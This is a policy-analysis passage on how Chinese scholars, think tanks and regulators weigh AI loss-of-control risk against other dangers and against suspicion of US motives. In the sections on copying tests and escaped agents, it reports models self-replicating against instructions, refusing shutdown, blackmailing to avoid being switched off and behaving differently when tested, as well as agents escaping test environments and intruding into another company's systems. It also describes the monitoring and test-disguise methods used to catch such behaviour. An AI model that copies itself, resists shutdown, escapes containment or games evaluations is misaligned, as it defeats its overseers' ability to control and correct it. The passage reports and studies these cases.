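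The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* a month later. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. More than 71,000 people had signed by an early count. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported that Yao and Zhang Yaqin were among them.

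The table lists the signatories from Chinese institutions, including those in Hong Kong. Published accounts name only some signatories of the pause letter, the superintelligence statement and the London declaration, so someone may have signed even where those rows show a dash.

| Text | What signatories asserted | What they demanded | Policy scholars | Computer scientists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
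| Pause letter, March 2023 | Advanced AI can pose profound risks | Six-month pause in training beyond GPT-4 | — | Zeng Yi | — |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction risk should be a global priority | No specific action | Bryan Druzin (Hong Kong) | Zeng Yi, Zhang Yaqin, Zhan Xianyuan, Zhang Jianyi, Cai Hengjin, Qin Hongwei, Zhang Hongyi | Brian Tse; Alvin Wang Graylin (HTC China); two philosophers in Hong Kong |
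| IDAIS-Oxford, October 2023 | AI may pose an existential risk | Global coordination; a third of AI research spending for safety | None | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang | None |
| IDAIS-Beijing, March 2024 | AI could cause a catastrophe | Bans on specific abilities and uses | Xue Lan, Fu Ying | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Li Hang | Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Tian Tian (RealAI), Edward Tian (investor) |
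| *Science* article, May 2024 | Control could be lost irreversibly | Safety spending; readiness to halt development | Xue Lan, Gao Qiqi | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin | None |
| IDAIS-Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a global public good | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees, verification | Xue Lan, Fu Ying | Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Tang Jie, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao; Zhang Yaqin on one list | None |
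| IDAIS-Shanghai, July 2025 | Some systems already undermine control | Mandatory evaluations, verifiable red lines, safe design | Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Gao Qiqi | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Xu Wei, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie, Pan Xudong | Wei Kai and Hu Naying (CAICT), Tian Tian, Zhu Yibo (StepFun), Brian Tse |
| Red Lines call, September 2025 | Human control will become harder | International red lines by the end of 2026 | Xue Lan, Liang Zheng, Bryan Druzin (Hong Kong) | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun, Zhan Xianyuan, Tang Jie | Brian Tse, Qi Jiayin, Yin Lan and a few members of the public |
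| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A rush to superintelligence is dangerous | Prohibition until two conditions are met | — | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin | — |
| IDAIS-London, April 2026 | AI-enabled attacks are imminent | Joint prevention, testing, delayed release | — | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin | — |

### Priorities, red lines and prohibitions

Agreeing that extinction risk is a priority commits a person to very little. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign sincerely, since that means about eight million expected deaths. Someone who opposes every regulation proposed so far and thinks engineers will solve the problem could also sign sincerely.

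Signatories of the Red Lines call agreed that governments should set some worldwide prohibitions on AI. They did not have to believe that AI could cause human extinction, since concern about disinformation or unemployment is reason enough to sign. The campaign's examples of what to prohibit include AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, a sensitive subject in China, but its organizers do not focus on endorsing any specific red line, so it would be wrong to report that Xue signed a call to ban mass surveillance. The organizers describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree.

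The Beijing statement, which Xue and Fu signed in 2024, is much more demanding because its signatories named the abilities they wanted to ban, including autonomous self-improvement. For anyone who expects superintelligence to come from self-improvement, this is close to a ban on superintelligence.

A prohibition on superintelligence restricts what companies may try to build, however they intend to use it. It would not affect today's chatbots, so a supporter may well have opposed the 2023 pause. It also has no end date, and would be permanent if scientists never reached a consensus. China Daily's introduction to its interview with Zeng called the proposed prohibition "temporary", which makes the letter sound milder than it is.

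Some people signed a weaker text but not a stronger one. Cai, Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute and Qin Hongwei of the AI company SenseTime signed the extinction statement but are not on the Red Lines list. However, of the 13 people from Chinese institutions who accepted the specific Beijing bans, only five also signed the vaguer Red Lines call as individuals. Fu is one of the other eight. In Shanghai two months before the call, she and Gao had asked for verifiable red lines, so they are unlikely to have stayed away because they objected to the idea. Three of the eight worked at organizations that signed the call.

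The available evidence is too limited to show which policy scholars supported the superintelligence statement and which abstained. The Asia Business Daily report names two Chinese scientists among thousands of signatories, so it doesn't show that Xue or Zeng refused to sign.

### What a signature can show

Many of the same people organized and signed these ten texts, so the texts are not independent polls. Yao and Zhang Yaqin convened the dialogues whose statements they signed. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, signed the Oxford and Shanghai statements and the Red Lines call. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, signed the Shanghai statement and backed the Red Lines call. Tsinghua University reported that Tegmark also spoke alongside Xue and Zeng on the Sanders panel.

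The group of policy scholars is even smaller, with only four from mainland universities identifiable on the extinction statement, the *Science* article, the first four dialogue statements and the Red Lines call: Xue, Fu, Gao and Liang. All but Gao work at Tsinghua. A scholar in another city who has never met the organizers may not have had occasion to sign, so most missing names are not evidence of what those scholars believe.

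Even a prominent scholar's missing signature may not indicate disagreement, since travel, timing or an employer's rules could also explain it. Zeng, who had warned the UN Security Council about extinction, signed the first three dialogue statements but not the one from Shanghai. Two months later he signed the Red Lines call and wrote in support of it that "it takes the World to save ourselves and our next generations". Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai dialogue, which his laboratory helped to host, but he is not listed as a signatory.

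Xue's name on three dialogue statements is better evidence of his views than his name on the Red Lines call, because signing the statements took more effort. Dialogue participants spend up to four days discussing the risks and agreeing on a text, and they can try to change sentences they dislike. Supporters of the call fill in a form, and the campaign's public list includes students and a parish priest. The dialogue statements are still imperfect evidence, since participants who want to keep others involved also accept sentences they would not have written themselves.

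Signing the dialogue statements probably carried little political risk in China. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, by IDAIS's account. They met officials and company executives again after the Shanghai meeting. A scholar who signs a text that officials welcome may be sincere, but signing it does not show that the scholar would take a risk for the belief. Official approval might even be a reason to sign. According to the Carnegie Endowment, AI safety became a legitimate policy concern in China partly because senior Chinese figures signed the extinction statement and attended the 2023 AI summit in Britain, though the concern ranked below economic growth.

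Supporting a prohibition on superintelligence could be riskier, because it conflicts more directly with China's drive to develop AI. Yet People's Daily interviewed Zeng only a few months after the letter was published, so the subject was not taboo. For companies, the risk depends on the wording. Z.ai could support the Red Lines call without changing what it was building, because the call doesn't specify any prohibited capabilities. Z.ai's chief executive took a greater risk in Beijing, where the signatories specified which systems nobody should develop.

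## The view that loss of control is possible but other AI dangers come first

Some people accept that AI might one day escape human control but want the government to focus for now on fraud, cyberattacks and unemployment. They think a loss of control is unlikely soon and that ordinary regulation can handle existing dangers. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a similar outlook among Chinese policymakers, who largely see AI as "powerful but governable".

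Calling AI "governable" is a claim about institutions as much as machines. If a chatbot leaks customers' data, a regulator can order the company to fix it, then retest it and punish the company if nothing has changed. That works because the harm is visible, somebody owns the system and the system doesn't resist repair. A loss of control would remove at least the last of these conditions, so the view that other dangers come first depends heavily on how far away a loss of control is.

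People can misuse AI without losing control of it. Xiao Xi, dean of the School of International and Public Affairs at Jilin University, warns in a journal essay that terrorists could use models stripped of their safety training to obtain or reconstruct dangerous biological material. According to Concordia AI's summary of the essay, Xiao also complains that the Biological Weapons Convention has no binding means of verification and that no binding treaty covers AI. The warning does not show that Xiao ranks biological misuse first among AI dangers, however, and few Chinese authors publish an explicit ranking.

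### How CAICT ranks the dangers

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a 58-page report on November 24, 2025. According to Concordia AI, CAICT prioritizes risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is.

- High priority goes to severe and likely dangers that already appear in current systems. CAICT gives no examples.
- Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority. The harm is fairly low, but the technology is mature and leaks are likely.
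- Loss of control of AGI, along with AI self-awareness, is a "medium-low priority". CAICT rates its severity as very high, but its near-term likelihood and technological maturity as low.
- Low priority could go to applications still at the proof-of-concept stage, or to threats with a limited reach even in cyberspace.

CAICT also recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, so it isn't telling the government to ignore the problem.

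A practical argument for this order is that a regulator with a small staff can measure a present danger, and measure it again after a company claims to have fixed it. CAICT, for example, tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Testers without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. CAICT rated two of the models high risk and nine medium risk. Nobody has a comparable figure for an AI takeover, and a rule written for AGI in 2025 might not suit the system that is eventually built.

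In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the political scientist Jeff Ding notes that CAICT anonymizes most of its test results. The tests would be more useful if customers could see which models failed.

People who agree that loss of control is less urgent than other AI dangers may still disagree about which dangers come first. Concordia AI found no discussion of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in CAICT's report, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had previously stressed them. Three days after the report came out, the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control that described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent".

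A second CAICT report, from January 2026, is mostly about everyday harm. CAICT writes that governments around the world have turned from broad "macro" risks to those that hold back industry, such as data security, biased algorithms, false output and users' emotional dependence on chatbots. In its own tests, language models gave false output more than 10% of the time, and models that also handle images or sound did so more than 30% of the time. CAICT cites a Chinese news platform that blocked over 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI content in 2024, and says false information has grown from a tool for deceiving individuals into a threat to public knowledge. It also lists changes to employment among AI's social effects and argues that companies can't deal with job losses alone.

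According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, its four authors have ties to CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. Its focus on commerce and public order is therefore unsurprising and is weak evidence of what university scholars think.

CAICT also acknowledges in its January report that the probability of events such as AI-driven job displacement, or the use of AI for biochemical weapons, is hard to calculate, which complicates any ranking of dangers by likelihood. If so, rating loss of control as having "low near-term likelihood" is also a judgment rather than a calculation, however reasonable it seemed in 2025.

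### An illustration of how the weights matter

The scores below are invented for illustration and are not CAICT's. Each danger gets one to five points on each of CAICT's three criteria.

| Danger | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Total with equal weights | Total with severity counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack code written by AI | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 21 |
| Chatbot data leaks | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 16 |
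| Loss of control of AGI | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 17 |

When all criteria have equal weight, loss of control ranks last by a wide margin. Tripling the weight of severity moves loss of control above data leaks, but severity would need more than seven times the weight to move it above attack code. Someone who cares a great deal about severity could therefore still put cyberattacks first.

The ranking depends heavily on the maturity column. Loss of control looks unlikely soon largely because the technology is immature, so scoring both likelihood and maturity lowers its total twice for nearly the same reason. Without that column, data leaks score seven and loss of control scores six, and doubling the severity scores reverses their order.

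A five-point scale also leaves little room to distinguish between the worst outcomes. The table rates losing control of AGI as two and a half times as bad as a data leak, which nobody who fears human extinction would accept. But if the scale had no upper limit, anyone who could imagine a terrible enough disaster could push it to the top of the list, which CAICT's approach at least prevents.

Some Chinese legal writing supports giving more weight to the worst case. Weng Chunlu (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance"), asks what it would take to prevent an AI "Chernobyl". Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, criticizes researchers for treating AI like any other social risk and neglecting its effects on the future. He recommends safety thresholds, planning for the worst case and fault-tolerant backup systems.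 His worst case includes runaway AI, but also energy use and social breakdown that burden later generations.

### Light rules, with more caution at the frontier

In an October 2025 article in *Science*, a group of Chinese legal scholars and industry experts defended light regulation but also raised concern about extreme risks. The group included Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, who led the drafting of China's two "model" AI laws. It also included Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek. Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) reports that researchers at Tongji University's law school led the team, which judged China's rules notably effective at encouraging open-source innovation while containing risk.

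As Concordia AI explains the argument, Chinese regulation leaves room for innovation because it focuses on companies that provide AI services and exempts scientific research and open-source model releases. The group wants the government to simplify and harmonize the existing rules, possibly in a single AI law.

Their tone changes on the most capable models, where they acknowledge that misuse of open-source models could create "extreme risks" and propose "a more cautious approach" to frontier systems. They also call for international cooperation on extreme risks and urge Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" in demonstrating safety.

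The two halves of the article are in tension, because the exemption covers the release of open models and the group is worried about the misuse of those same models. A criminal who downloads one will not register as a service provider. Employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek signed a call for caution, which is notable because both companies publish open models and benefit from the exemption, although being "more cautious" will place little burden on the companies until it becomes a rule. Zhou has gone further elsewhere by proposing that the State Council be able to suspend dangerous AI projects, and he belongs only partly to the camp that ranks loss of control below other dangers.

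Zhang Linghan is more typical of this view. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Chinese regulators have stepped in when particular applications "began to generate tangible social concerns", starting with content recommendation algorithms. Zhang praises this "small, fast and targeted" method because it keeps pace with the technology and leaves room for innovation. She sees it as a step toward a more comprehensive law, and thinks good governance may depend more on trying out and refining tools than on a grand design.

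Regulating problems as they appear suits harms that start small. Regulators noticed the problems with recommendation algorithms, wrote rules and could revise them. The same method would work for loss of control if minor incidents came first and people took them seriously, but it would fail if the first tangible sign were the catastrophe itself.

In an interview with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, quoted in ChinAI, Zhang acknowledged that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular adversarial testing. They rely mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers" and on timely reports to the government. That may be enough while loss of control remains remote, but it gives officials few independent ways to notice when the risk grows.

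### Falling behind as a danger

Caution can also harm a country's security if it leaves the country without the technology to defend itself. The computer scientist Han Honggui, a dean at Beijing University of Technology, makes the core of this argument in an essay for Study Times, the Central Party School's newspaper. According to Concordia AI, Han argues that conventional cyber defenses are slow, manual and bound by fixed rules. Malicious software that uses AI to rewrite its own code can evade tools that look for known patterns, and an attack that breaks one point in a network can set off a chain reaction. He therefore wants defenses that use AI to predict attacks and adapt to them.

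By Han's reasoning, a country that restrained its own AI while its rivals pressed ahead would leave its banks and power grids with outdated protection. Han writes about networks, not national strategy. His essay supports the broader claim that failing to develop AI is itself a security risk only with the added assumption that a country can't count on buying or borrowing the tools from abroad.

Events in 2026 made that addition more plausible. The Straits Times (2026), in an article also titled *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. It also describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated an intrusion in July. The company used the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.2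 because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

Policy scholars add other reasons. Su and Jia warned that nuclear-style secrecy would widen the gap between countries with AI and those without. They also object to viewing AI through the US-Soviet rivalry, because that leaves out every other country. A report from Fudan University's AI governance center argues that export controls and technology alliances can limit the choices of small and medium-sized countries. It recommends helping developing countries build lasting AI capacity of their own, so that cooperation doesn't create a new dependence. Xiao expects AI to improve early warning of biological threats and points out that developing countries struggle to access important safety databases.

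The argument is strongest for defensive tools and for wider access to existing ones. It doesn't show that each new frontier model makes its owner safer, since a model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Owning a model also doesn't protect against losing control of it. Every government can reason the same way, so the argument tends to speed up the race that gives each of them reason to worry. This is one reason some scholars propose narrow talks between China and the United States.

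### Copying tests and escaped agents

Scholars who rank loss of control below other AI dangers argue that it is not close. Some of the best-known evidence against this is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's finding that more than half of 21 models showed a tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication.

In the overload scenario in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), models had to keep an online service's response time below 50 milliseconds as demand rose. Some copying was sensible, so the researchers counted how often each model made more copies than the task required. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72b did so in all ten trials, making 66 copies in total. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 also completed the task every time, but it made only the 20 copies it needed.

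*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a broader risk report that includes a similar experiment, explains why the tasks had to be achievable. If the goal were impossible, testers couldn't tell whether the model copied itself because of poor judgment or because nothing else would work.

Several of the results support ranking loss of control below other AI dangers. The models in the load test used an ordinary administrative command on computers they already had permission to manage, so making too many copies looks more like careless use of resources than an attempt to escape. Models differed widely, which suggests that developers can train the fault away. Asking a model to reason before acting also helped. The larger of two Qwen3 models made too many copies in 80% of trials with reasoning and in 100% without it. In simulated wars and pandemics, however, a Tsinghua group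 found that stronger reasoning often made models more dangerous, so reasoning may reduce clumsy mistakes without reducing deception.

In a follow-up experiment that is harder to dismiss, the Shanghai researchers told the models not to use any of the cluster's resources, which ruled out new copies. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in 20% of trials, down from 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 still did so in every trial and the larger Qwen3 model, without reasoning, in 90%. Claude made no more copies than the original task needed, so it scored well on the measure of excess copying even though it broke the rule. An operator who had given that instruction would probably care more about the disobedience than about the number of copies.

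The American firm Frontier Security reported in August 2026 that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had broken out of a British government testing environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The July intrusion at Hugging Face is more troubling in one respect, because the OpenAI agents responsible had escaped and reached another company's systems.

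Chinese regulators treat such behavior as one more operational hazard. In May 2026 they issued joint guidelines for AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with less supervision than a chatbot. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Under this approach, an escaped agent is a serious incident that people can contain and learn from, while the AGI scenario in CAICT's ranking is a separate, more distant problem.

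CAICT's January 2026 report takes the laboratory evidence seriously. It cites experiments in which OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests and Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of trials when it faced being switched off. To catch such behavior, the report suggests misleading a model about whether it is in a test, disguising tests as routine jobs, and monitoring a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. These methods are sensible, but the first two work only while testers can fool the model, and the report also cites research in which models with strong reasoning behaved more safely in tests than in real use.

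The number of systems is also a problem. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models. Rules requiring every developer to have good detection and recovery are difficult to enforce on that scale, particularly for open-weight models.

Estimates of likelihood can also become outdated quickly. In late 2025 Concordia AI described PACEbench, a Chinese test of seven frontier models' hacking abilities. None of the models could get past real defenses such as web application firewalls, and the researchers concluded that AI did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. Less than a year later Chen was warning about the threat American models posed to critical infrastructure. CAICT judged the risk of loss of control at about the same time as that test, before agents had escaped into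 another company's systems. Its own criteria now support a higher rank for loss of control, even without giving severity extra weight. In the illustration above, raising the likelihood and maturity scores for loss of control from one to three would bring its total to 11, one point below data leaks.

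## The view that warnings of catastrophe serve American interests

Some Chinese scholars suspect a connection between warnings about AI and American export controls. Many of the best-known warnings come from American companies and research groups, and since 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit sales of advanced chips to China. In these scholars' view, the country that leads in a technology has an interest in calling it too dangerous to share. If other countries agree, they may accept limits on what they buy and build. They will also need help from the companies that know the technology best, many of which are American. The warnings could serve American interests in this way even if the evidence that AI is becoming harder to control is sound.

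Huang and Yao treat American leadership in AI as a tool for maintaining hegemony. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that such pessimism became more common in China after Washington began restricting sales of AI chips. This suspicion may therefore come more from chip policy than from any study of AI risk.

The skeptics make four separate claims:

- People exaggerate the danger of an AI catastrophe.
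- The danger is real, but the United States uses it to justify export controls.
- Safety rules would fix the present ranking of countries and companies.
- Western bodies choose which risks count.

Only facts about AI can show that people exaggerate the danger. The skeptics could be right about the political questions of motives, rules and influence even if AI were likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Securitization theory and AI

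Several Chinese scholars rely on securitization theory, which European international-relations scholars developed in the 1990s. In this theory, a speaker with authority declares that something valuable faces a grave threat. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take measures that would otherwise be hard to justify. For instance, an American official might tell Congress that Chinese AI endangers the nation, then ban the export of a chip that companies could previously sell abroad. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies the theory to 25 American statements about AI.

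Securitization theory describes how people come to treat something as a threat, whether or not the threat is real. A government that asked for emergency powers to deflect an approaching asteroid, for example, would be securitizing a real threat.

Chinese writers often use *anquanhua* (securitization) as a criticism. In *美国对华关系安全化评析* ("An assessment of the securitization of US relations with China", 2023), Ding Di, a researcher at Tongji University, writes of "securitizing manipulation" and describes how Washington tied trade, scientific cooperation and cultural exchange with China to national security. Ding argues that this became a trap, because the more the United States invests in treating China as a threat, the more it loses, yet the policy also makes it harder for American leaders to soften their position.

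Su and Jia apply the idea to AI. They argue that people who compare AI with nuclear technology focus on the one thing the two share, which is that each stands out from other technologies of its time. The comparison encourages governments to treat AI as the key to national power, which makes secrecy seem natural and publishing an open model look like helping an enemy. Su and Jia also worry that AI will absorb so much money and attention that countries miss the next important technology.

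Su and Jia accuse American hawks of using the nuclear comparison because it supports a policy they already want. They say the hawks promote Cold War comparisons to rally voters behind a hard line on China. Su and Jia propose "desecuritization", which means focusing again on what the technology actually does and basing policy less on fear.

Jinghan Zeng, now a professor at City University of Hong Kong, argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that China's central government also securitizes AI, presenting it as a security matter in order to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. This is a reason not to treat securitization as something only the United States does.

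Chinese scholars also issue warnings that suit their own country. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of American military AI on China-US strategic stability"), warn that the American military's use of AI could encourage a preemptive nuclear strike. They attribute the American program to a pursuit of hegemony and advise China to improve its own AI-enabled fighting ability while promoting global rules. Their warning supports the case for Chinese military spending, but it may still be correct.

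### Whether people exaggerate the danger

Su and Jia come close to saying that the danger is overblown. They write that expert warnings, rather than real disasters, have made the public afraid of AI, which has had no equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. They want academics to calm people down, partly by comparing AI with less frightening things such as the internet and electricity. They also suggest aspartame and polyethylene, which they consider similar to AI because they are ingredients of other products. They advise against letting superintelligence and doomsday scenarios dominate the discussion.

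This advice fits badly with Su and Jia's own idea of "common ignorance". If nobody can say in advance what AI's dangers are, then Su and Jia can't say that people overestimate them. They answer that uncertainty is normal in international security and that people should learn to live with it. That is a good argument against panic, but it doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. A year after their article appeared, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in was far less serious than a missile crisis, but it makes the absence of past disasters less reassuring.

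Suspicion of American motives doesn't do much to support this claim either, because influential Americans also have reasons to play down the danger, and many of them work against such warnings. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the technology industry has used competition with China to argue for both less regulation and export controls. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, wrote that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global dominance. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from CSIS in Washington, dismisses talk of an existential threat as "nonsense with no basis in fact".

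### Li Yan's distrust of Washington and fear of AI

In her 2025 interview, Li Yan of CICIR, the security think tank, expressed distrust of the United States but still believed that AI might escape control. According to Concordia AI, she said the United States had included cognitive warfare, meaning attempts to shape how people in other countries think, in its military planning since 2015. She argued that AI models with an ideological slant now made such operations subtler and extended their reach. She also compared American policy toward China with earlier efforts to contain the Soviet Union and Japan.

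Yet she also warned of loss of control, and noted that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had compared that risk to pandemics. By citing the United Nations, she could take the danger seriously without relying on an American company.

Li also criticized Washington for deregulating at home while practicing technology diplomacy with a small group of allies. This criticism implies that she thinks the United States does too little about AI's dangers, not only that it exaggerates them. Distrust also increases the risk of the great-power misjudgments she feared, which may be why she ended by calling the search for workable AI governance a shared challenge.

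Li's interview shows that one person can hold both beliefs, but not how common this is. Zhang Xin also combines them in *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to keep a firm hold on the initiative in AI governance"), a commentary for the Global Times, a Party-run newspaper. Zhang accuses certain Western countries of trying to use AI to hold back others, and also lists loss of control as a danger. But it comes last in a list that starts with biased algorithms and misuse of data, so the commentary is weaker evidence of real concern than Li's interview.

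### Safety as a reason for export controls

In *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (2025), Lu Chuanying and the doctoral student Cai Yue, both at Tongji, argue that as Chinese models caught up, the United States went from wanting to stay ahead to wanting to lock in the gap. The Biden administration described its policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies. Lu and Cai write that it has become a "big yard" with "deep walls", meaning restrictions that cover companies, finance, computing power and skilled people.

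Some of the best evidence for this view is US policy on selling AI chips to China. In April 2025 the United States moved to block sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, but in July it let them resume in return for about 15% of the revenue. A government that seriously believed these chips could lead to human extinction would be very unlikely to accept a share of the revenue from selling them. In January 2026 the Trump administration also approved limited exports of the H200, a much stronger chip.

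Lu and Cai tend to treat American policy as a single plan continued across administrations. They even say the Trump administration tightened a procurement rule in February 2024, when Joe Biden was president. But they don't present fear of catastrophe as the basis of current policy. They criticize Trump for putting competition ahead of safety, and cite Vice President J. D. Vance's remark in Paris that worrying too much about safety would not win the future of AI.

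Western accounts of the controls also emphasize rivalry. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the aim as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States more time to advance its own. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, defends the controls on the ground that China wants advanced AI for its armed forces. The skeptics are therefore right about the main purpose of the controls. Since the controls are aimed at a rival, American officials have had little need to invoke runaway AI to justify them.

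The connection is closer outside government. People concerned with AI alignment first popularized the idea that large-scale computing power is a choke point, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Anthropic joined the two arguments in a May 2026 policy paper. According to the news site Domino Theory, the company reasoned that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would release products faster and test them less, and both governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

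Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* attributes that paper to Anthropic's desire to handicap cheaper competitors. The article is by the newspaper's reporters rather than policy scholars. They cite an estimate that Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as OpenAI's for the same output, and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. They also mention the company's job advertisements for geopolitical analysts, which offer up to $295,000 a year.

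Anthropic clearly stands to gain from weaker Chinese competition, which is a reason to check its argument, but the argument could still be sound. Chinese scientists who fear loss of control, such as Zheng Nanning, also say that competition weakens oversight. Anthropic's case is more doubtful on how the United States would use the 12 to 24 month lead that the company hopes for. American companies could spend the extra time on testing, but they could also use it to extend the lead, and Vance's remarks don't suggest that the government would stop them.

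The United States has also restricted its own companies' AI on safety grounds. In 2026 it briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, reportedly because Mythos made hacking easier. According to the CEPA commentary on the episode, the danger was overstated and the controls made the United States look like an unreliable partner. Still, the controls hurt an American company and foreign customers well beyond China, so rivalry with Beijing doesn't fully explain them.

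China may adopt similar controls. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that Chinese officials have been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models since June 2026 but have decided nothing. Suspicion already affects trade in both directions. An article from Tsinghua CISS says the United States plans to put Chinese models through extra security reviews. It also says Alibaba banned internal use of Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese database reported a backdoor in it.

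### Who would gain from safety rules

Su and Jia warn that nuclear-style rules would remind countries that started late of the limits the Non-Proliferation Treaty places on them. Governments might then rush to develop AI before the rules took effect, causing the arms race that the rules' supporters want to prevent. Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) make a related complaint about military AI in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* ("Trends and new developments in global AI safety governance"), writing that the United States and Europe use legally non-binding "soft rules" to build their own advantage.

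Whether a rule would preserve America's lead depends on what it limits. A ban on selling chips or sharing models keeps late starters behind, but a ceiling on what any model may do lets them catch up, because the leader has to stop there. If American laboratories stood at 100 on some scale of ability and Chinese ones at 80, a worldwide ceiling of 100 would let the Chinese laboratories close the gap completely. The proposed prohibition on superintelligence, which Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed, is such a ceiling. Expensive mandatory tests would mostly favor large companies over small ones, and China has many of each.

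Some rules would burden Chinese companies more than American ones. These include delaying the release of open-weight models, which Yao and Zhang Yaqin supported in London in 2026. Probably not everyone who asks for such rules wants to protect American firms.

Chinese strategists also care about which countries lead in AI now. In July 2026, Jiang Tianjiao argued that AI should be a public resource for common development, not a tool of competition and monopoly for a few countries. Di Dongsheng, an international-relations scholar at Renmin University, is more direct about national advantage. In *China's AI Strategy*, he recommends using subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Sharing AI widely could make access fairer and also increase China's influence, just as a safety rule could prevent accidents and also protect an American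 lead.

### Who decides which risks count

In an essay on AI's greatest risk, first published in China Daily, Dong Ting asks why countries go back to competing after scientists warn that AI threatens human survival and officials express agreement and sign declarations. Dong's explanation is that the participants do not agree on what the greatest risk is, so each is free to promote a definition that suits it.

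In Dong's account, American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley and presents the big American companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe's emphasis on ethics and trustworthy AI builds on its experience of regulating data protection. Companies favor safety tests they do well on, and each profession warns about the dangers it knows how to study.

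Dong applies the same analysis to China, whose description of AI safety as a global public good "challenges Western dominance". The claim that Western bodies choose which risks get attention then becomes the broader and more convincing claim that everybody tries to. The Chinese state is well placed to do so at home. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes how the Cyberspace Administration of China, a body under the Party's propaganda department, issued the standards that put political content among the main risks of generative AI.

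These definitions affect how governments act. Qi Haotian (2025), in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), argues that countries that disagree about the size of a risk also differ in their willingness to cooperate and in the precautions they take. Qi, an associate professor at Peking University, expects more friction as a result. A government that sees little danger in a model is likely to suspect a hidden motive behind another government's demand for strict tests. Cai Cuihong's *超越"修昔底德陷阱"?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?") describes great powers as competing over narratives as well as standards. Cai, a professor at Fudan, also warns against overusing the term "AI security".

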